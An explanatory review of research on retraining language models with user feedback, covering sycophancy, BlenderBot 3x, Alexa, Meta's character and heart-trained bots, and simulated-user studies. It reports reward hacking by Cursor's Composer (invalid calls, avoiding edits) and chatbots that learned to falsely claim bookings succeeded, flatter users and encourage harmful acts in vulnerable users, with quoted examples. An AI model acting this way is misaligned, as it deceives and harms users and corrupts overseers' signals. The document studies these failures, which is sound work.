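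Training on typed feedback has given mixed results. Each experiment ran for one round on existing logs of real users' conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69 to 81.5 percent of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any decent conversations might have helped. Liu and colleagues used both praise and complaints to train Vicuna-7b, a model that could already chat. After training on the LMSYS feedback, its score stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on a simple set of questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder set drawn from real users' requests.

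Liu and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite disappointing answers to address the users' complaints. Training on these rewrites raised Vicuna's scores on the simple questions, but on the harder ones it did worse than training on answers the stronger model wrote without seeing the complaints. The researchers suggest that the harder questions were already specific, and that the training taught Vicuna to look for unspoken wishes when it should have followed the instructions.

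Some developers judge users' satisfaction by their behaviour, such as whether they replied at all, rather than by their words. The choice of signal can determine which faults the feedback loop encourages. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several such signals. When the method favoured long conversations, annotators preferred the resulting responses to the original model's by 12 points. But signals based on replies and length also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages. Favouring messages that got any reply produced the most controversial ones, perhaps because people tend to reply when provoked. When the team combined length with signs of joy in the user's response, the share of controversial messages fell from 17 to 8.5 percent.

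### Who reacts, and to what

A product's design affects which errors reach the developer. The eBay study *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 8 had no feedback tool. In other products, the tool was inside a menu or appeared only when the user hovered over a response. The feedback forms always included categories for poor quality, but only some included harm, bias or offensive content.

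Thirteen eBay users then tried a prototype while imagining that a feature had gone wrong. If the response was just unhelpful or irrelevant, they immediately used the thumbs. If the problem seemed serious, some ignored the thumbs and looked for a way to report it or contact customer support. They also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the latest response or the whole feature. This was a small study of shoppers and sellers, and people may act differently when the harm is real. But if chatbot users behave the same way, dangerous answers will get too few thumbs-down for their severity, and the complaints will go to customer support, which may have no connection to training.

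The mix of conversations that users rate can also change as a model improves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sampled more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, and warns that they differ from ordinary traffic and may contain problems more often. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions became more common in this sample over time. One possible explanation is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people rate conversations for that reason, and conversations rated for other reasons make up more of the sample. An increase in a problem among rated conversations is therefore weak evidence that the problem is becoming more common overall.

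### When people prefer the wrong answer

Averaging ratings makes a shared bias worse. If each of the 101 ratings has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time. Retraining then compounds the bias, as in the small model. The best-studied shared bias is a preference for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

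Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether the ratings used to train early chatbots favored responses that agreed with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of responses that crowdworkers had compared, used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, and measured which features predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

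The researchers also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. For each prompt, crowdworkers chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and one that explained why the user was wrong. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. They usually chose the truthful reply, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model for the chatbot Claude 2 preferred the agreeable reply 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining why, the reward model preferred the agreeable reply 95 percent of the time across all the prompts.

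Those crowdworkers had no stake in the answer, but real users often do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again, even though it left them more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends.

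According to a 2025 preprint of the same research, one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference in users' reactions may therefore come from a dislike of being condemned. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often took neutral replies as support. Nobody knows who was at fault in the live conflicts, so the clearest evidence that users prefer wrong answers comes from the two imagined conflicts.

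*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people like agreement in general or only when their claims are valid. For three collections of human choices, a language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The figures below show, in percentage points, how often people preferred the response that agreed more minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

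| User's claim | HH-RLHF: paid crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena: visitors to a public site | Community Alignment: annotators in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the most common result was that both responses agreed with the user equally, and much of the remaining preference was for agreement with true claims (top row). This weakens the case that people reward flattery. The bottom row matters more for a model that is repeatedly trained on its users' feedback. When a user made an invalid moral claim, annotators in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred the less agreeable response, while visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred the more agreeable one. Arena visitors rate answers to their own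 questions, so they are the group most like the users of a deployed chatbot. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points when the stakes were high.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the annotators' instructions and partly to who the annotators were, but the two effects can't be separated using the data. They also point out that a model could learn the wrong lesson from fair ratings. If most of users' claims are true, rewarding agreement is usually right, but the model may learn to agree even when a claim is false.

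In real conversations, users sometimes thank a chatbot for responses that misled them. *Who's in Charge?* describes about 50 cases in which people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted stories that Claude had endorsed. Some wrote messages such as "you've opened my eyes", and most gave no sign of regret. In about 50 other cases, people sent a partner, a relative or an ex a message that Claude had drafted, then told Claude they regretted it. The researchers could count that regret only because it appeared in the same conversation. If someone regretted the message a month later, or told a friend instead, the log would contain only their initial approval, such as "perfect, I'll send this".

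## Have models improved when retrained on their own conversations?

Retraining on conversations has usually improved a model for a round or two, even when the feedback was as noisy as BlenderBot 3's. Few published tests run much longer. Among these longer tests, people used a social chatbot more after seven of its eight updates, a part of Alexa lost accuracy as it retrained, and small shopping agents improved for a week and then almost stopped buying anything.

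### Paid partners, one or two rounds

The self-feeding chatbot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019 chose its replies from a fixed list. The researchers tested it by giving it a message and 20 possible replies, and counting how often it picked the one a person had written in reply. After training on 131,000 examples of people talking to each other, it was right 44.7 percent of the time. Adding 120,000 examples from crowdworkers' conversations with the bot raised this to 46.3 percent. The same addition helped more when the bot had been trained on only 20,000 human examples, raising its accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 percent.

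Half of the added examples were ordinary replies from satisfied partners, and half were answers to the bot's question about what it should have said. The answers were more useful, and 20,000 of them helped about as much as 60,000 ordinary replies. Each answer addressed a reply that the bot had just flagged as a mistake.

Those results cover one round. The team then retrained the bot on 20,000 corrections and collected 20,000 more from crowdworkers' conversations with the retrained version. A bot trained on both batches scored 37.1 percent, compared with 36.7 percent for a bot trained on 40,000 corrections from conversations with the first version alone. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests that feedback is more useful when it addresses the model's current mistakes.

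The researchers also tried training the bot to imitate its own replies. Accuracy fell from 30.3 to 19.3 percent, or to 22.7 percent when they kept only replies that seemed to satisfy the partner. They then built a filter to find the bot's best replies, but at most 70 percent of those it selected were really good. They explain that complaints tend to resemble one another, whereas a good reply looks like normal conversation. A chatbot's obvious failures are therefore easier to find in a log than its successes.

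Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, ran a similar experiment with bots that could search the internet. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk proposed tasks, such as finding a small hypoallergenic dog, and asked a bot for help. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not and, if not, said what had gone wrong. If the bot had searched for the wrong thing, they wrote a better query. If it had overlooked a useful search result, they pointed to the relevant passage. Otherwise they wrote a better reply. The conversation then continued from the corrected version, so that a bad reply didn't affect later ones.

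The first round of retraining improved SeeKeR, the stronger of the two original search bots. Crowdworkers judged 49.3 percent of its replies good before retraining and 59.1 percent after it had learned from both the satisfaction marks and the detailed corrections. Satisfaction marks alone raised the share to 55.5 percent, and free-text comments alone raised it to 51.3 percent. The corrections were also useful as part of the training data for BlenderBot 3, which is nearly 60 times larger and reached 64.8 percent.

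For the second round, the team released the retrained bots to the crowdworkers, collected a new and larger set of dialogues, and trained again. On unfamiliar tasks, the overlap between the bot's words and those of a reference answer rose from 20.9 to 21.5 on a 100-point scale. The team reported no human ratings of this model, and word overlap is a poor substitute for them. In the first round, overlap on unfamiliar tasks rose by only 0.1 points, while the share of replies that people called good rose by ten percentage points. The second round's improvement might therefore be large or too small for people to notice. The second round also supplied 9,817 training dialogues, compared with 5,592 in the first, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

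The team acknowledged that asking organic users for such detailed feedback might drive them away.

### Choosing what to learn from public conversations

In the 2023 paper that compared BlenderBot 3's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with paid ratings, Xu and colleagues also used the public conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first tried several methods on a smaller version with 3 billion weights. The table shows how each choice of training data affected the share of replies that the team's reward model labelled good and the word overlap with replies written by experts.

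| Data added to training | Reward model's score | Overlap with expert replies |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All of the users' messages | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All of the bot's messages | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| The bot's messages, with users' own thumbs as labels | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| The bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| The bot's messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
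| The same, with a second pass | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The main reward model was trained on paid labels and safety data as well as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Every row after the first also includes some public dialogue data, which made little difference on its own.

Imitating all the users' messages made the bot worse, which is unsurprising because many of those users were hostile. Imitating all the bot's old messages changed little, since good and bad ones were mixed together. The bot did improve when a reward model labelled every message as good or bad and the team trained on both kinds. This training made the bot more likely to repeat good messages, and made each word of a bad message less likely relative to another word the bot might plausibly have used there.

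The reward model's score is weaker evidence for this method than it appears, because the same model labelled the training data. A bot that had only learned the reward model's quirks would also score well. Overlap with expert replies is a partly independent check, and it also rose, but only from 16.5 to 17.5. Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the reward score but lowered the overlap.

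The reward score also failed to reflect a loss of safety. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 percent after the training that had raised the reward score to 90.4 percent. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because safety was only one of many things the reward model had learned to score, and because some of the messages it labelled good may have been unsafe.

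They needed several attempts to repair this:

- Training the bot to avoid its unsafe replies brought safety back to 64.8 percent, but often made it incoherent, perhaps because it had no examples of what to say instead.
- Teaching it a stock reply for sensitive subjects raised safety to 99.4 percent. But the bot then used that reply in harmless conversations too, and its reward score fell to 39.7 percent.
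- Teaching it varied refusals that named the subject, and penalising those refusals in harmless conversations, raised safety to 99.6 percent and kept the reward score at 90.4 percent.

The safety figures have the same weakness as the reward scores, because the classifier that measured safety had also helped to choose the training examples.

Crowdworkers judged the full model, which has 175 billion weights. They rated 85.3 percent of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 88.7, 90.9 and 94.4 percent after one, two and three passes of training. After each pass, the bot wrote new replies to conversations in the same log, the reward model labelled them, and training continued. The public never used the intermediate versions, so the passes were not rounds of deployment. During training, the team noticed that the reward model was failing to detect repeated phrases and missing punctuation, and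 added rules to catch them.

They then put the final version on the public website, which completed one round with organic users. These users liked 3.47 percent of its messages, compared with 2.12 percent for the old version, and disliked 1.40 percent, compared with 1.63 percent. The results come from only 957 conversations, and complaints about nonsense and repetition rose slightly. Still, the results agree with the crowdworkers' judgement and come from people who had no part in labelling the training data.

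### When a system misreads its own corrections

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, provides evidence from many more rounds, although the part that learned was a system that rewrites customers' requests before Alexa acts on them, not a large language model. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this system learned and how its own success then interfered with its learning.

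Suppose many customers ask for the song "Team" and Alexa transcribes the request as "play theme". The request fails, so they try again with "play team by Lorde", which works. The system finds this pattern in the logs and learns to replace the first request with the second. Requests transcribed as "play theme" now get the right song. But if the system ignores its own rewrites when it learns from the new logs, "play theme" appears to work without one, so the system drops the rule. The requests start to fail again, the system relearns the rule, and the cycle repeats.

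Always counting the rewrite as part of the conversation causes a different error. Suppose the request "play la da dee" works, but the system wrongly changes it to "play lady". Customers complain, and the original request looks faulty in the logs. The system takes a long time to detect that its rewrite caused the complaints, and may never detect it.

The repair was to keep the request and the rewrite separate in the logs, and to decide case by case how far to trust the rewrite. For each pair, the system estimates how often the request succeeds when left alone and how often it succeeds when rewritten. It then calculates

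α = P(success rate when rewritten > success rate when left alone).

If α is close to 1, the system keeps the rewrite in its record of the interaction. If α is close to 0, it mostly ignores the rewrite and links the original request to what the customer said next. It also gives a rewrite less weight if the customer follows it with something that sounds similar, since this suggests that Alexa still misinterpreted the request.

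As Ponnusamy and colleagues retrained the old and new systems on fresh feedback, the old one became less accurate over time while the new one improved. They then ran a live test with customers in six languages for nearly six weeks, with daily updates, or around 40 rounds. Failures were 23 to 31 percent less common with the new system than with the old one, depending on the language.

The system still has two weaknesses. A separate program decides which logged exchanges count as failures, so the system inherits that program's mistakes. And if a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, the system may need about as many bad results as it has stored good ones before it stops using that rewrite. The team relied on other safeguards, which update more often, to limit the damage.

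The same mix-up could happen with chatbots. If a safety filter replaces a model's reply before the user sees it, but the log pairs the user's thanks with the original reply, training will reinforce text that the user never read.

### Reward hacking in a code editor

Cursor's models learn from professional programmers at work, and the company releases new versions within hours. In a post on Tab, Cursor's suggestion tool, Jackson and colleagues report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. The retrained version makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the one before, and users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but the tool interrupted them less often with suggestions they didn't want.

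The gains for the coding agent, Composer, were smaller. In a live test of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3 percent faster. Cursor doesn't say how many rounds produced either product's results.

Composer also learned to reward hack, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Composer works by issuing commands called tool calls, such as reading a file or running a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, probably because it looked like a technical fault. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures didn't count against it. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as bad examples.

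The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often correct. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, and the reward included no incentive to stop asking and start work. Engineers monitoring the share of responses with edits saw it fall steeply and changed the reward to stabilise it.

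Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but people with work to do will notice that something is wrong. They describe each attempted hack as a "bug report" that helps them improve the system. This fairly describes how the two faults ended, but in both cases engineers had to rewrite the rules. Before they did, further rounds of training made the problem worse, because the model had found a way to keep failures out of its score and programmers' annoyance could not correct it.

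### Eight public releases of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of chatbot releases by Meta. The model plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, then released eight more by April 2025. It tested each of these eight for a week by giving one random group of users the new version while another kept the current one.

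The tests measured what Meta calls engagement breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much they used them, among those who did). Seven of the eight releases improved on both. The largest gains from a single release were 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent.

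Users' reactions had only a secondary role in this loop. After each release, Meta sampled recent conversations and had trained annotators compare possible replies. It trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to help train the next version. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used them to select some of the training examples, but found such signals too noisy to be the main reward. It started each new version from Llama 3.1, its general-purpose model, and included some of that model's original training data in the training. This may have limited how far errors could accumulate.

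Version 12 was the exception. It left breadth almost unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9 percent. On prompts from public conversations, the reward model had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons. The usual range for successful versions was 50 to 65 percent. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not score reliably.

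They now aim for a preference rate of about 60 percent, treat anything above 65 percent as a warning, and look for large gaps between the two sets of prompts. They kept to these limits for the next three versions, and engagement improved again. Both checks use the reward model and stored prompts, so a developer can run them before releasing a model.

These eight rounds are good evidence that a company can keep improving the measure it chooses. They provide little evidence about factual errors, because a false reply that people enjoyed would raise engagement as much as a true one.

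### Learning from the next message

BlenderBot 3x and Meta's characters learned mainly from labels and scores, which lose much of what users write. The method in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* uses the words directly. For each token in a logged reply, it compares the probability the model gives that token with and without knowledge of the user's next message:

signal = log [ P(token, given the conversation and the next message) / P(token, given the conversation) ].

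Training makes the token more likely if the signal is positive and less likely if negative. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for only yes or no. Given this complaint, the model would have been less likely to write the words after "YES", so training discourages those words but not the "YES" itself. The researchers call this approach self-distillation.

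The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, improved on all five main tests. For example, its win rate in AlpacaEval, where an automatic judge compares its answers with another model's, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1 percent, but its score on difficult mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

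The method worked fairly well on noisy data. When trained on a random sample of WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval and at following instructions, although its score on the difficult questions dropped from 14.0 to 13.4. The signal was also close to zero when a user changed the subject, for example by asking for 27 × 4 after the model had drafted an email. Ordinary imitation of the logged replies cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score by half, to 18.9 percent, so the method's benefit came from the users' messages rather than from copying the replies.

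But the replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models in this experiment were not learning from their own conversations. The researchers came closer to a deployment loop with simulated users, whose reactions and judgements came from other language models. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat the original model's more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model's answers soon changed to match.

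That flexibility is useful for style, where the user is always right, but it makes the model only as reliable as its users on facts. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from hostile feedback.

Other recent methods rely on even less human input. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a model extracts lessons from the text it gets back from its tasks, such as error messages, and is trained to absorb those lessons into its weights. It can then be redeployed to repeat the process, without a reward model or human labels. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from one user reaction per task. The model retries the task from a saved copy of the situation and scores its new attempts itself, using the user's reaction as a guide. This improved two small models, including on tasks they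 had not seen before. The model's own scores can be wrong, and Tan and colleagues work out when the benefit of extra attempts outweighs those mistakes.

### Improvement that does not last

Self-scoring can look successful for several rounds before it fails. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night for up to 365 simulated days. In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts the model should learn from that night. The model started at about 13 out of 100 on a separate set of shopping tasks used to measure progress.

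When the judge was told whether each purchase was right, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there, and the one such run that lasted a year ended at 61. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Showing it the user's reaction before it judged did not prevent the decline. In five year-long runs of that kind, the average score more than tripled to a peak of 52 around day 6. It was back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, a decline that a six-round study would have missed.

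Kongsilp suspected that the model was bad at evaluating itself, so he trained a second small model to read users' reactions and kept it frozen throughout. With more realistic users, who were sometimes vague or polite about failure, two of five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

Each of those three had learned that night from one to three failed attempts that ended with warm thanks. In one, a user wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the frozen judge gave the attempt its highest score. The training method gave this mistake more weight because it counted each step of an attempt as a separate example, and a failure could take 15 steps while a successful purchase took three or four. When Kongsilp counted each attempt only once and required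 five new lessons before any training, two of the five runs still collapsed.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1 percent of those in which users complained politely or gave up for successes, compared with 15.8 percent for the previous judge. With the new judge, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but they fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though almost no failures had entered their training data. He attributes the decline to having too few training examples, because a judge that accepts only clear verdicts rejects many real successes.

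These models are tiny and their task is narrow, and they mostly learned to finish a purchase. Before training, they bought something in 19 percent of the test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, they did so in 99 percent, but the products matched the requests no better. Each night's training reused only the 150 most recent examples, so earlier successes soon dropped out of the data. A larger pool might slow the decline. Still, across 97 two-week runs, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

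In a final experiment, the models worked in simulated customer service for 30 days, changing flight bookings and shop orders. The customers saw only the conversation, so they could not check whether a change had gone through in the company's database. The frozen judge interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80 percent of the attempts it chose for the models to learn from, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it.

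## What does a model learn when users' approval is the target?

When training rewards customers' thanks for failed work, as in Kongsilp's simulation, it also rewards whatever helps produce those thanks, such as confidently saying that the job is done.

When reinforcement learning scores a model by users' approval, the model can raise its score by giving better answers, but also by hiding failures, flattering users or changing what they want. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells someone on warfarin that ibuprofen is fine and that pharmacists tend to be overcautious. The user may press thumbs-up and never ask a pharmacist, and so never make the complaint that might have corrected the chatbot. In the small model, w (the rate at which users approve wrong answers) was fixed, but a chatbot that influences its users can raise w from one round to the next.

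### Repeated rounds with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards its thumbs-up replies and away from its thumbs-down ones, then let the new version talk to new users. They repeated this until the users' satisfaction stopped rising.

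| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels tempted to gamble, steal, take drugs or turn violent, and wants support | Encourage the user and leave out the likely harm |
| Bookings | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the dangers, so that more users go ahead |
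| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original chatbot tended to agree with users about politics and sometimes gave bad advice, but otherwise behaved well. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour could arise only through random variation in the chatbot's replies, and its safety training often discouraged the replies that earned the most reward. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

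The same thing happened with three versions of Gemma 2, a family of Google models, including one with 27 billion weights. Errors clearly compounded, although the users were simulated. Each model's slightly worse replies in one round supplied the examples that made it worse in the next.

### A small group of exploitable users

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of users. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, similar to the notes in a product's memory. Some profiles suggested that the user was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these exploitable users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful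 behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The chatbot also learned the harmful behaviour when users' profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of users, the only clue was a favourite colour, shown by items such as a lucky red armband for exploitable users or a blue stress ball for the others, and the chatbot learned even faster than before. In another follow-up, the two groups opened their conversations the same way, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with exploitable users and in 20 percent with the others, who had never rewarded such behaviour.

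The small model shows how easily a developer could miss this. Suppose that 98 percent of users approve 60 percent of wrong answers, the remaining 2 percent approve 90 percent of them, and everyone approves 80 percent of right ones. If the chatbot can't tell the groups apart, the majority's reactions determine what it learns, and errors die out for everyone. If it can, and 10 percent of its answers are wrong at the start, then after 20 rounds 54 percent of its answers to the small group are wrong, even though its overall error rate has fallen to about 1.1 percent.

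Standard tests missed much of the harm. Two tests of sycophancy checked whether the chatbot changed its answers or feedback to suit the user's stated opinion, and a third test measured toxic language. Training often had little effect on the scores, even when every user was exploitable. When only 2 percent were exploitable, the scores matched the original chatbot's. Yet the harmful behaviour also appeared outside the training settings. For example, a chatbot trained only on the advice setting also lied consistently about bookings. A language model could spot the more blatant cases by reading conversations like those in training, but only the developer has such conversations.

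The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10 percent exploitable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. They gave it two profiles of the same man, who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier and feared losing his job. The chatbot told him to take a small hit when the profile suggested he depended on it, but urged him to stay clean when given the other profile. In the first case, its reasoning included "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". More often, the written reasoning presented harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its replies, so a developer who relied on it could be misled in either direction.

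### Safety data and filters

To try to prevent the harm while still training on users' feedback, Williams and colleagues mixed public safety-training data into every round, up to three quarters of the total. The chatbot still learned most of the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, but it scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so it looked safer than it was.

That result seems to conflict with the theory of trusted data. In the small model, if trusted data make up three quarters of each round, a rare error dies out unless users approve it more than four times as often as a right answer. But the trusted data in that model cover the same questions that users ask, while the public safety data covered other conversations and may have contained few examples of how to answer a gambler who wants encouragement. Training on only the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of conversations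 also changes a model much faster than training on every approved answer.

The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before training. They tested versions with a simple instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, as well as one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

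In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim false successes, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but the judge still missed much of this steering. Those conversations stayed in the training data, so users' approval reinforced the steering.

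The judge did better in therapy talk and politics, where the conversations it let through were much less harmful than average. Even so, the chatbot learned to give blatantly harmful replies from examples that were only borderline. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a similar problem at Google DeepMind, in training that did not use live feedback. It examines negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a contrived test, all unwanted traits of a Gemini model. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the training answers with another model's answers removed the confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The paper attributes those two traits largely to the model that wrote the training examples passing on its behaviour to the model trained on them. In a deployment loop, the previous version of the model usually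 writes the examples, so a fault could get past a filter even if no remaining conversation clearly shows it.

### How much simulated users can prove

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harm. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. The booking setting is also unrealistic, because its booking tool always fails.

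Their reply relies on the 2 percent result. If training can exploit such a small group, the simulation has to be accurate for only a few people. Some real users want validation, react before the harm appears, can't see what the chatbot did, or deliberately encourage bad behaviour. The researchers wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, and do not estimate how often it would. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), in which models learned to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. They argue that evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the evaluator who will judge it.

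This answers doubts about the users well, but the rest of the training was also artificial. The main experiments had no separate reward for accuracy or safety. Every therapy conversation involved a temptation, and every conversation received a rating. In a real product, such conversations are a small share, few users rate them, and other rewards may discourage the harmful behaviour. A group of 2 percent might then have too little influence to matter. The experiments are strong evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but weak evidence about how common it is in products.

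### Hearts in a live product

Companies had already used real users' engagement as a training target. One example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot platform. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think engagement training could have contributed to one case involving Chai, but their evidence is that published screenshots closely resemble their own results, and this resemblance can't establish the cause.

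*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides firmer evidence from a randomised test at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and do so for about one in a thousand. The team chose hearts over thumbs because users who gave hearts to a higher proportion of replies on their first day were more likely to return in the second week. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which differed only in how much the predicted hearts counted in training.

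| Weight on hearts (helpfulness 0.7, safety 0.3) | Change in users' hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users, in a single round. The two versions trained on hearts became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Their replies also included goodbyes more often, because people tend to leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. Replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The most heavily trained version sometimes repeated its goodbyes turn after turn. Per 100,000 replies, that version earned about 28 more hearts than the baseline and produced about 2,080 more replies containing "bye".

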